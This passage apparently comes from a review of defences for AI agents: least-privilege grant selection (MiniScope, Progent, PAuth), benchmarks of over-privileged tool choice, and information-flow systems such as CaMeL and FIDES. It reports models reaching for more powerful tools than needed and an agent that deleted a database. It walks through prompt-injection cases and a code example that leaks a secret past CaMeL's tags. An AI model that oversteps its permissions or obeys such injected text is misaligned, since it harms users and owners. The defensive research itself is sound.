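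Short leases help mainly when the harmful action is an accident or when the attacker has to wait for an opportunity. An agent that can write for 6 minutes instead of 20 has less time to make a damaging change. But an agent following an attacker's instructions can request a new lease whenever it needs one, as the coding agent did with the private repositories. A shorter lease then offers little protection if the envelope includes the harmful action, the ceiling allows it and the budget has at least a minute left.

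## Deciding how little authority a task needs

An owner who sets an agent's baseline, or picks the permissions for a fine-grained token, has to decide what the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle refers to "the least set of privileges", but there may be more than one such set, because two sets of permissions may both be enough for a job without either being smaller than the other. Even when one set is the smallest, a person or program has to work it out from a request in plain language.

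### Comparing two grants

Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, compares grants by the operations they allow. A grant F is a set of scopes, and A(F) is everything those scopes allow when held together. A task T is the set of operations that the agent must carry out. Then:

```
F is sufficient for T     if  T ⊆ A(F)
F is no larger than G     if  A(F) ⊆ A(G)
```

A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only part of what it allows. A task can have several minimal grants. Suppose an agent needs to read a calendar, and only two scopes allow this. One also allows reading the user's contacts, and the other also allows deleting events. Neither scope allows everything the other does, so both grants are minimal.

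This ordering covers permissions, not authority. Of two incomparable grants, the one with fewer operations could therefore still carry more authority.

Xu studied how often tasks have more than one minimal grant, using Google and Microsoft tables that list the permissions that allow each operation. The Google tables cover 23,852 operations. Microsoft's cover Graph, the interface through which programs reach a company's mail, files and user accounts. Xu built tasks from operations that belong together in the tables, such as everything a program can do with one kind of resource, and listed every minimal grant for each task.

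On Graph, 29.8% of 493 tasks had more than one minimal grant when the program acted for a signed-in employee, and 30.7% of 450 tasks did when it acted in its own right. For personal accounts, 33.3% did, but of only 24 tasks. On Google, only 3.2% of 2,822 tasks had more than one, probably because Google's scopes are finer. Agents doing real work might encounter such tasks more or less often, since nobody observed these tasks in use.

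One of the Google tasks is to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Two scopes are minimal:

| Scope | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

An owner who mainly fears leaks might choose `bigquery`, because a hijacked agent could read from fewer services. If damage is the main concern, the owner might choose the "read-only" scope instead, although it still allows 61 operations that Xu counts as changing something.

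Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but the levels often don't show which of two permissions grants less authority. For example, a program that needs to list and create the records of which apps may act for users can hold a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (web addresses for particular functions) or one that reaches 11, and both are level 4. In the two larger groups of tasks, 67.4% and 74.4% of incomparable pairs, where neither grant contained the other, had the same level. About 61% of pairs in which one grant was smaller also tied, which shows that the scale is coarse.

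Counting what each grant allows does not always show which of two grants is smaller either. Xu scored each grant by the number of operations it allows, the number that change something, the number of services it reaches, and whether it includes any administrative functions. For 28.7% of the incomparable Google pairs, which grant was smaller depended on the measure. The same was true on Graph for 23.4% of pairs when the program acted for an employee and 15.7% when it acted for itself.

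What counts as "least" therefore depends partly on the company that designed the permissions. If two grants are each sufficient, everything the task needs lies in their overlap, so the company could end the conflict by offering a permission for only that overlap. Otherwise someone has to decide which risk matters more. Xu recommends showing the competing grants to whoever approves access, so that a program does not make this decision unnoticed.

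The problem hardly grows when an agent requests access step by step, as the Model Context Protocol recommends, at least on Google. In 23,448 simulated workflows, a program that took the narrowest grant at each step ended up with the smallest grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time.

### Six models choosing a grant

Xu also asked six leading models, each from a different company, to choose between grants. For each decision, Xu gave the model a Graph task and a list of sufficient grants, some larger than necessary, and told it to choose the one that added the least authority. The models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions.

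Despite that near-perfect result, in 22.1% of the decisions another grant on the list was at least as small as the chosen one on all four measures and smaller on at least one. This can happen because a grant of any size counts as minimal if no other sufficient grant fits inside it. The permission that reaches 355 endpoints is minimal because the one that reaches 11 includes something the larger one lacks. The models chose a grant that was smallest on every measure in only 66.7% of decisions. A benchmark that checks only whether the choice was minimal would not distinguish those grants from larger minimal ones.

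In another test, every option was minimal and the models saw only the names of the permissions, which is usually all an agent has. They chose the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one with the most 20.6% of the time. When Xu told them how many operations each grant allowed, they chose the narrowest 79.9% of the time. Their choices also varied between attempts. With some randomness switched on, a model gave the same answer all five times in 73.7% of cases.

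### The type of operation and its arguments

Even the smallest possible grant may allow far more than the user asked for. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The bank can offer a scope that allows transfers, but that scope doesn't limit the amount, the recipient or the number of transfers. An agent with this scope could send $1,000 to somebody else.

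Finer scopes help only up to a point. A bank could create a scope for transfers of up to $500, but not one for every combination of amount, recipient and date. An OAuth extension lets a request include exact values, and a macaroon could carry the restriction "$100, to Bob only". In both cases someone has to know the values when the agent receives its access. If the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, nobody knows the amount until the card company reports the balance.

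A list of approved values like ScopeGate's is no easier to prepare, because an assistant that books a flight and then pays a plumber needs a different list for each task.

Xu cites a 2003 argument by Schneider that no general method can compute the minimum privilege a task needs. Researchers instead analyse a substitute for the task. MiniScope uses the agent's plan, Progent uses a policy written by a language model, and PAuth uses the user's request translated into code.

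### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and the services it uses. The program starts with each service's public documentation, which lists the scopes that allow each operation. It then arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, placing one scope below another if it allows only some of the other's operations.

MiniScope's hierarchy ranks permissions by how many kinds of operation they allow and ignores whose data those operations reach, which sometimes gives odd results. In Google Calendar, it places `events.readonly` below `events.public.readonly` because `events.readonly` allows fewer kinds of operation. It therefore treats permission to read events on all of a user's calendars as narrower than permission to read events on public ones.

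When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the tool calls it intends to make, and MiniScope looks for the set of scopes that allows them all while granting the least authority. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not find this set, because several scopes can allow the same call. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

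Suppose a plan needs calls *a* and *b*. One scope allows *a* and two unrelated calls, another allows *b* and two different unrelated calls, and a third allows *a*, *b* and two more. Choosing separately would give the agent two scopes and six calls, while the third scope alone would give it four. MiniScope finds such combinations by solving an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

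```
minimise     cost(v1) × x1 + cost(v2) × x2 + ...
subject to   at least one chosen scope allows each call in the plan
```

Each *x* is 1 if MiniScope chooses that scope and 0 if it does not. MiniScope weights each scope by the number of operations it allows. Scopes that the user has already granted stay at 1, so the solver finds the smallest addition to them.

MiniScope settles most of the conflicts that Xu describes by choosing whichever option allows fewer operations. If it counted operations across all of Google's services, it would choose `bigquery` for the metadata task, even though that scope allows more than twice as many changes. Developers can decide which risk matters more by replacing the operation count with a different measure.

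MiniScope prompts the user to approve any new scopes and checks each call before forwarding it. The agent never receives the user's real credentials. If the user has approved only reading and the agent revises its plan to follow an email's instruction to delete messages, the new plan triggers a request for deletion rights, which the user can refuse.

Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to examine the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. Six requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only the ability to read mail. Scopes covering 32 operations would have been enough for that, but it requested scopes covering 50, including operations that change and delete mail. Language models were less reliable than the solver at choosing scopes. Given the plan and the documentation, commercial models found the best set for 70% to 83% of requests,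 and open models for 20% to 34%.

MiniScope treats the model as untrusted, but it relies on services to behave as documented and on the user to recognise an excessive request. Because the plan comes from the untrusted agent, the solver finds the least authority the plan needs, which may be more than the task needs. For a vague request such as "tidy up my inbox", a plan that deletes hundreds of emails may look reasonable to the user. MiniScope also cannot stop an agent with permission to send email from sending it to the wrong person, because the scope is the same for every recipient.

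### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also checks the arguments of tool calls. Its policies are lists of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool under certain conditions. For example, a rule might allow a chat message only if the recipient is Alice. Prohibitions take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

In the latest version, from May 2026, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and revises it during the task. In the main example, a user called Alice asks her agent to do what a particular email says:

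1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email turns out to be a to-do list, which asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes new rules for reading mail and posting to Slack. These expand the policy, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up Alice's Slack name, and the model restricts the posting rule to that name. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
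4. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If this fools the model, it may propose a rule that allows sending email. That would be another expansion, so Progent blocks the call unless someone approves the rule.

Progent uses an SMT solver, rather than the language model, to decide whether a change expands the policy. An SMT solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Here it looks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If such a call exists, the change needs approval. Without approval, the set of allowed calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink, whatever the model writes.

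On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues had set it to approve every policy expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so this figure measures only how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. GPT-4o's first policy, without any updates, cut the share to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had to approve few of them.

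These policies sometimes allowed more than a task needed, because the researchers let the agents use non-sensitive read-only tools in every task. On ASB, another set of agent tasks with planted attacks, 3.9% of attacks succeeded. Most of the successful attacks used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools, and the researchers doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

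*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent because hostile text in a tool's output could lead the model to loosen the policy. The approval step now prevents this if the approver refuses the change. The paper also points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which is still true. The solver can prove that a new policy is no broader than the old one, but not that the old one suited the task.

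Ambiguous requests make the approver's job harder. When the request is "Do what this email says," the email determines the task, so the useful Slack rule and the harmful forwarding rule both come from emailed text. The solver correctly identifies both as expansions, but the approver has to know which one Alice wanted.

### PAuth

PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, has the services work out what the user's request allows. Suppose a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, but only if the balance is over $1,000. The user signs the text of this request so that the agent cannot alter it, and the agent's software sends the signed text to both banks.

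Each bank's own language model translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Nobody runs this program. Ordinary code extracts the parts that determine each call the bank should expect, and the result is called a "slice". Chase's slice amounts to this:

```
balance = the figure that Citi reports for the card
require   balance > 1000
allow     transfer(from: user's Chase account,
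                   to: user's Citi card,
                   amount: balance / 4)
```

Chase cannot trust the agent to report the balance accurately, so Citi returns it in an "envelope", which holds the value, a description of the call that produced it, and Citi's digital signature. If the balance is $1,200, the agent passes the envelope to Chase and requests a transfer of $300. Chase checks the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides 1,200 by four and makes the transfer. If the agent requests $301, or names a different recipient, Chase asks the user whether to go ahead.

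The user never has to approve the intermediate steps, which matters because 44 of the 100 tasks in the evaluation needed at least three tool calls. Sharma and colleagues drew these tasks from banking, shopping, travel and office work. They prepared 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for instance by changing an amount, using a different tool or skipping a condition. PAuth let all 100 tasks through, and it stopped each of the 634 calls and asked the user about it.

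PAuth requires an exact match, so it blocks the altered calls almost automatically once the rules are right. Letting legitimate tasks through is harder, and success depended heavily on how the tasks were worded. The researchers had first rewritten the unclear tasks. With the original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a question to the user. One of the other 29 asked the agent to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" on Slack. The rewritten version gave her name and email address and listed two channels.

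An agent can do this rewriting, but PAuth treats the agent as untrusted, so the user has to check the new text carefully before signing it. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt could request a broader slice than the user intended. If the user signs such a prompt, PAuth will enforce the wrong task. They also want researchers to measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents. By that standard, the 29 tasks that needed a question are as informative as the 634 blocked calls.

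PAuth also depends on each service's model to translate the request correctly. Sharma and colleagues argue that a bad translation would usually block a legitimate call, because a mistaken rule is unlikely to match the exact amount and recipient an attacker wants. This argument is convincing for random errors, but the agent and the bank may use similar models. Both models could misread an unclear sentence in the same way, and the bank would then approve the wrong payment.

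Each service must also be truthful about its own data. It sees the text of the whole task, so Chase learns why the user is making the payment. A service that does not keep sessions separate could let an agent repeat an authorised call from another session. Adoption may be the largest obstacle, since every service that handles sensitive actions has to install PAuth or rely on a trusted intermediary. Cost is a smaller concern, as translating a task cost under four US cents on average with each of the four models tested.

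### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

Within the limits that such systems set, an agent may still have several tools that can do the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents pick the least powerful one.

Each of its 544 scenarios gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are standard tools, and three have more power than the task needs. In one scenario, the agent must change the manager listed for a single employee. It could use the normal personnel system, which validates the change and notifies people. It could also write directly to the employee database, or update every company directory at once with master credentials. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works. The agent has five turns.

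A choice counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three standard ones. Six of the eleven agents did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors were an important trigger. In 5 scenarios GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool, in 13 it switched to one after a single standard tool had failed, and in 35 it switched after two had failed.

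Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. For one Qwen model, such training cut a measure of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is not very surprising, because a request to update an employee's manager is harmless. Yang and colleagues had more success training models specifically to prefer weaker tools and to keep trying after an error, which cut Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

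*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that even stronger models often choose a more powerful "skill" than a task needs. A skill is a set of written instructions that tells an agent how to do a certain kind of task and which tools are appropriate. Ten models each had to choose one of 20 skills for each of 600 requests about email, online shopping or files. They failed between 35.5% and 52.7% of the time, nearly always by choosing a skill that was more powerful than necessary. When a broader skill looked quicker or simpler, the failure rate reached 92.0%.

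FORTIS deliberately makes the broader options tempting by requiring fewer details from the agent when it uses them. It also gives each request a single least powerful skill, whereas nearly a third of the Graph tasks had no single smallest grant. Reviewers still disagreed about seven of 200 sampled FORTIS labels, mainly over whether one broad tool or several narrow ones counted as the minimum.

Different instructions probably explain much of the gap between these failure rates and Xu's result, in which models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of decisions. Xu told the models to add as little authority as possible, while Li and colleagues gave no such instruction for choosing a skill. The models may be able to recognise a narrower option but not look for one unless told to.

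Skills can also be too broad. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published skills and found that 6,590, almost 10%, took actions beyond what the user's task required.

### Labelling tools with their privilege

The prices in elastic least privilege encourage restraint only if agents respond to them. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested a simpler version of the idea in October. They ran ToolPrivBench on eight models, adding a label to the end of each tool's description. In the personnel scenario, the standard tools were labeled "write" with a cost of 3 or 4 out of 10, and the powerful ones "administer" with a cost of 8 or 9. Agents faced no penalty for ignoring the labels.

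The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. The researchers also tested an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after an error. The table gives percentages of scenarios for five of the models. "Early" means the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the standard ones, and "safe" means it finished the task without using a powerful tool.

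| Model | Early, no labels | Early, labels | Early, labels and instruction | Safe, no labels | Safe, labels | Safe, labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 56.6 | 40.6 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 12.7 |
| **Qwen3.5-397B** | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 |
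| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

The improvement came from the labels' content rather than the extra text. When Parkinson and colleagues kept the label format but listed each tool's typical response time instead, no model improved significantly, and DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of early choices rose by 12.1 points.

For most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. With labels, the share of scenarios in which Qwen3.5-397B chose a powerful tool early fell by 19.3 points, but the share in which it tried each standard tool once and then used a powerful one rose by 15.1 points. The powerful tool was still unnecessary in these cases, because any of the standard tools would have worked on a second attempt. ToolPrivBench's main measure does not count these cases, so it understates the unnecessary use of powerful tools. Without labels, Kimi K2.5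 chose a powerful tool early in 18.0% of scenarios but used one at some point in 87.3%.

The instruction made more difference to whether agents avoided powerful tools altogether, perhaps because it told them to retry. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction alone produced more safe completions than the instruction and labels together. A low rate of safe completion can reflect caution rather than recklessness. Claude usually tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often saying it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools.

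Labels may work less well in real use than in the experiment, where the costs perfectly separated standard tools from powerful ones in every scenario. In a smaller test on two models, replacing 30% of the costs with random numbers left most of the benefit. Labels can therefore contain some honest mistakes and still help, but the result also suggests that an agent may follow a false label, so an attacker must not be able to edit the labels. The experiment did not include a budget that could run out, and models newer than the eight tested may respond differently.

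## Controlling what untrusted information can influence

An agent with only the permissions its task needs can still serve someone other than its user. Suppose a user tells an assistant to "send Bob the document he asked for". The assistant has to read the meeting notes to identify the document, open it and send an email, so it needs all three permissions. But if other people can edit the notes, a line in them could change which document is sent or who receives it, and every permission check would still succeed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns security teams that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised.

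Permissions determine what an agent can read and do. Information-flow control is a separate branch of computer security that tracks where data came from, what it may affect and where it may go. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes a growing number of agent defences that work this way, because text that looks harmless can still cause harm through what it influences.

### Confinement and covert channels

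*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer can stop the program from reading anything except its input, but the program might still pass that input to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. A leak usually leaves no sign, whereas wrong answers at least give the customer evidence for a complaint.

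The program could write the data to a file its owner can read, or keep it until the owner next runs the program. It could encode the data in the customer's bill, which the owner has to see. It could also alternate between heavy and light use of the processor, a pattern that another program on the same machine could detect by measuring how fast the computer is running. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information.

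Cutting the program off from everything else would prevent leaks but is impractical. Lampson proposed instead that a confined program keep no memory between runs, and that any program it calls be either trusted or confined too. The customer would also determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, and the owner could accept or refuse the job. To hide the program's effect on the computer's speed, the operating system might have to slow the program down or generate fake disk activity.

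According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner thought in a 1975 reply that system designers could close the other channels with little overhead, but that closing covert ones would slow computers unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit how much information a covert channel can carry. This may not limit the harm, because a program that chooses what to leak can use a single bit to reveal the most damaging fact (Schroeder de Witt, 2026, *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*).

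Most agents have much wider channels than these. For example, an agent that can load a web page can send private data to whoever runs the site by putting it in the page's address.

### Labels on data

An information-flow label records how secret a piece of data is or how far to trust it. Under the basic secrecy rule, data may move only to places at the same or a higher level of secrecy, so a program that has read a top-secret file cannot write to a secret one. Similarly, untrusted data must not affect anything that requires trusted data.

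Labels can also list people. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain how such labels combine when a program computes a result from two documents, x and y:

```
permitted readers of the result = readers of x  ∩  readers of y
possible writers of the result  = writers of x  ∪  writers of y
```

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read the other, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Anyone who could have written either document could have influenced the summary.

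Two policies then cover most of what an agent's owner wants. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted information led to it, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it.

Labels are harder to apply to a language model than to an ordinary program. The model's output may depend on anything in its context, so the safe assumption is that it carries every label in the context. After the model has read one stranger's email and one private file, everything it produces must be treated as both untrusted and private. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. The labels then no longer distinguish one output from another. The usual solution is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions.

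### CaMeL and Bob's document

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed splitting an assistant between a model that can use tools but never reads untrusted text and a model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, built on this idea in 2025 with CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison welcomed the system after two and a half years of little progress.

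For Bob's document, CaMeL would work roughly as follows:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no notes or emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which amounts to this:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
name     = extract("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = extract("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
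document = read_file(name)
send_email(to: address, attachment: document)
```

2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs these lines. When it reads the notes, it tags them with their source and the people who may read them. It does not show them to the planning model.
3. For each `extract` line, the interpreter gives the notes to the second model, which returns a file name or an address. If the notes contain an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox, the second model has no tool for doing so, and the planning model never sees the instruction.
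4. The interpreter tags both answers as derived from the notes. It then opens the document and tags that too.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes such policies as Python functions that receive the tool call, its arguments and their tags, and then allow or deny the call. Here, the policy would require every recipient to be a permitted reader of the document.

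Suppose an attacker has replaced Bob's address in the notes. The program stays the same, but the second model returns the attacker's address. Splitting the work between two models doesn't prevent this, since the attacker has changed only a value, not the plan. The policy still blocks sending the document to that address, because the attacker isn't a permitted reader.

A CaMeL tag describes a value's history and permitted readers, and the interpreter checks it before deciding whether to make a call. The CaMeL paper calls these tags "capabilities", but they are not object capabilities, because they give no access to anything.

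### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks in its original evaluation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that only two attacks succeeded in that evaluation. In one, a file told the agent to make a payment, an attack that CaMeL's creators had excluded from their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word at the user's request, which met the benchmark's criterion for a successful attack.

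Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. The results with GPT-5.2 were:

| | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **CaMeL, policies off** | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| **CaMeL, policies on** | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| **Randori, policies on** | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

With only 16 banking tasks, each run three times, the completion rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points or more. The difference between CaMeL with and without policies is still large, and it was similar with another model. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as blocking nearly all attacks at comparable task performance, which therefore seems too generous when the policies are on.

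Splitting the work between two models blocked nearly all the attacks, even without policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. The policies are meant to stop attacks like the changed address, which few of AgentDojo's attackers seem to have managed. An attacker who knew how CaMeL worked would probably concentrate on attacks of this kind.

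Randori completed more tasks because its planning model can "endorse" some untrusted data, which means the program marks a particular value in advance as allowed in a sensitive call. Without endorsement, the completion rate fell from 75.0% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another. The planning model chooses what to endorse before it receives any outside text, so an injected instruction cannot trigger an endorsement.

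Garby and colleagues also found flows that CaMeL's tags miss. This program tells an outsider whether the user's balance is high:

```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold:   tmp = False
if tmp:                   rich = False
if rich:                  send_email(outsider, "rich!")
```

CaMeL would block the email if the last condition mentioned the balance directly. But it updates a variable's tag only when the program assigns a value to that variable. If the balance is high, the third line runs and CaMeL tags `tmp` as secret. The assignment in the fourth line then does not run, so `rich` keeps its public tag and CaMeL allows the email. The loop that retries a failed program can also leak secrets. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and the loop can repeat this many times.

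An outsider would struggle to exploit the first leak because the planning model never reads the outsider's text. The leak matters more if the planning model pursues its own aims, or if an attacker persuades the user to paste in a harmful request. Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL would trust such a request. Garby and colleagues give computer-checked proofs that their own language has no such gaps. If a program contains no endorsements, even a fully compromised planning model cannot bypass the tools' checks, as long as developers have labelled the data correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

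### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model work one step at a time. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, or have an isolated second model answer a question about them.

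Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planning model needs only a yes-or-no answer about whether there is a request, so it limits its query to that. The second model then extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. The yes-or-no answer is still untrusted, but one bit is too small to hold an instruction, so a policy might accept it.

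With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent on AgentDojo. FIDES reduced this to 21 with its policies off and none with them on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes in the last case, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found that none was real. The percentages of tasks completed without an attack were:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
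| **Ordinary agent, no policies** | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| **Ordinary agent, policies** | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| **FIDES, policies** | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted data in variables therefore lets the agent complete some of the tasks that the policies would otherwise block, except in travel, where the policies blocked few tasks. FIDES also did better with a stronger model, completing 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably use the variables more reliably.

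No attacks succeeded partly because of how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a data field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so no attack could come through a field they had wrongly trusted. A company labelling its own data would not know the attacks in advance.

FIDES also deliberately ignores what someone could infer from the agent's choice of actions. Preventing such inferences would mean forbidding almost any public action after the agent had read something secret. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a competing tool, found that FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases in which data influenced an action only indirectly, and raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where no data had flowed. The competing tool missed three and raised one false alarm, though its creators also designed the test.

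### Instructions that cross between agents

Several agents can each run CaMeL correctly and still be insecure together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up a main agent with two sub-agents, one that read a database of job applicants and one that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but an attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

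The database agent and the main agent both handled the planted text as untrusted data, so it did not change their programs. The main agent then sent the messaging agent a request containing the summary, which still included the planted instruction. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planning model read the instruction and added a line to its program that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

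Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, in which one agent sends another a message and a separate set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model gets only the message. The interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool's output, so such data must be passed in the variables, where it keeps its tags.

They tested five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past separate CaMeL agents crossed from one agent to another, as in the job applicant example. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, which suggests that these attacks are becoming too weak to test the strongest models.

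On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. The researchers ran all these tests without data policies, so the results show the drop from fixing the plan in advance but not the further drop from the policies, which was large in the banking tests.

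Dividing work among more agents can also keep labels from spreading, because each agent sees less of the data. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) confirms this but finds that the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most people who connect tools to an agent will not label their data or write policies. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers them a simpler rule, which is never to give an agent all three of these:

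- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

If an agent has only two of the three capabilities, an attacker cannot both reach it and receive the private data. The GitHub tool server in Invariant Labs' attack provided all three by itself. Willison warns that users can accidentally give an agent all three by combining tools from different companies, a problem no single vendor can then fix. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying.

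Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which elastic least privilege includes in its ceiling, extends this to damage as well as theft. Its second property covers sensitive systems as well as private data, and its third covers making changes as well as communicating externally. An agent that needs all three in one session must be supervised, such as by a person who approves its actions. In Meta's example, an email assistant could follow the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders, working in a test environment with no private data, or writing only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft.

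As in elastic least privilege, each property must count for the whole session, even after the agent loses the access that gave rise to it. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page, loses web access and then opens the company's customer records. The page's instructions are still in the agent's context and can affect what it does with the records. If the agent then loses access to the records and regains web access, the records are still in its context and it can publish them. Each set of tools looks safe on its own, but the session has combined all three properties.

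Meta therefore defines a new session as one with a fresh context. It allows an agent to change configuration during a session if the change breaks the attacker's path, for example by permanently disabling communication before the agent opens internal systems. A fresh context is enough only if nothing else carries over. An agent that saves notes for its next session can pass on secrets and injected instructions, much as Lampson's program could if it had memory.

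These rules in effect put one label on the entire session. The ordinary agent with policies in the FIDES table gives a rough idea of how much this limits an agent. It could not take most consequential actions once it had read anything untrusted, and its completion rate on Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. But an owner can apply the rule by looking at a list of tools.

Meta presents the Rule of Two as a supplement to least privilege, and the rule does not address mistakes. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database apparently acted on no untrusted input, so it could have satisfied the rule even with access to a sensitive system and the power to change it.

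### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL is weakest when the agent's next step depends on what it reads. For example, the tools needed to "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do list" depend on what is in the list. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, 43.8% of its banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks as depending on data in this way.

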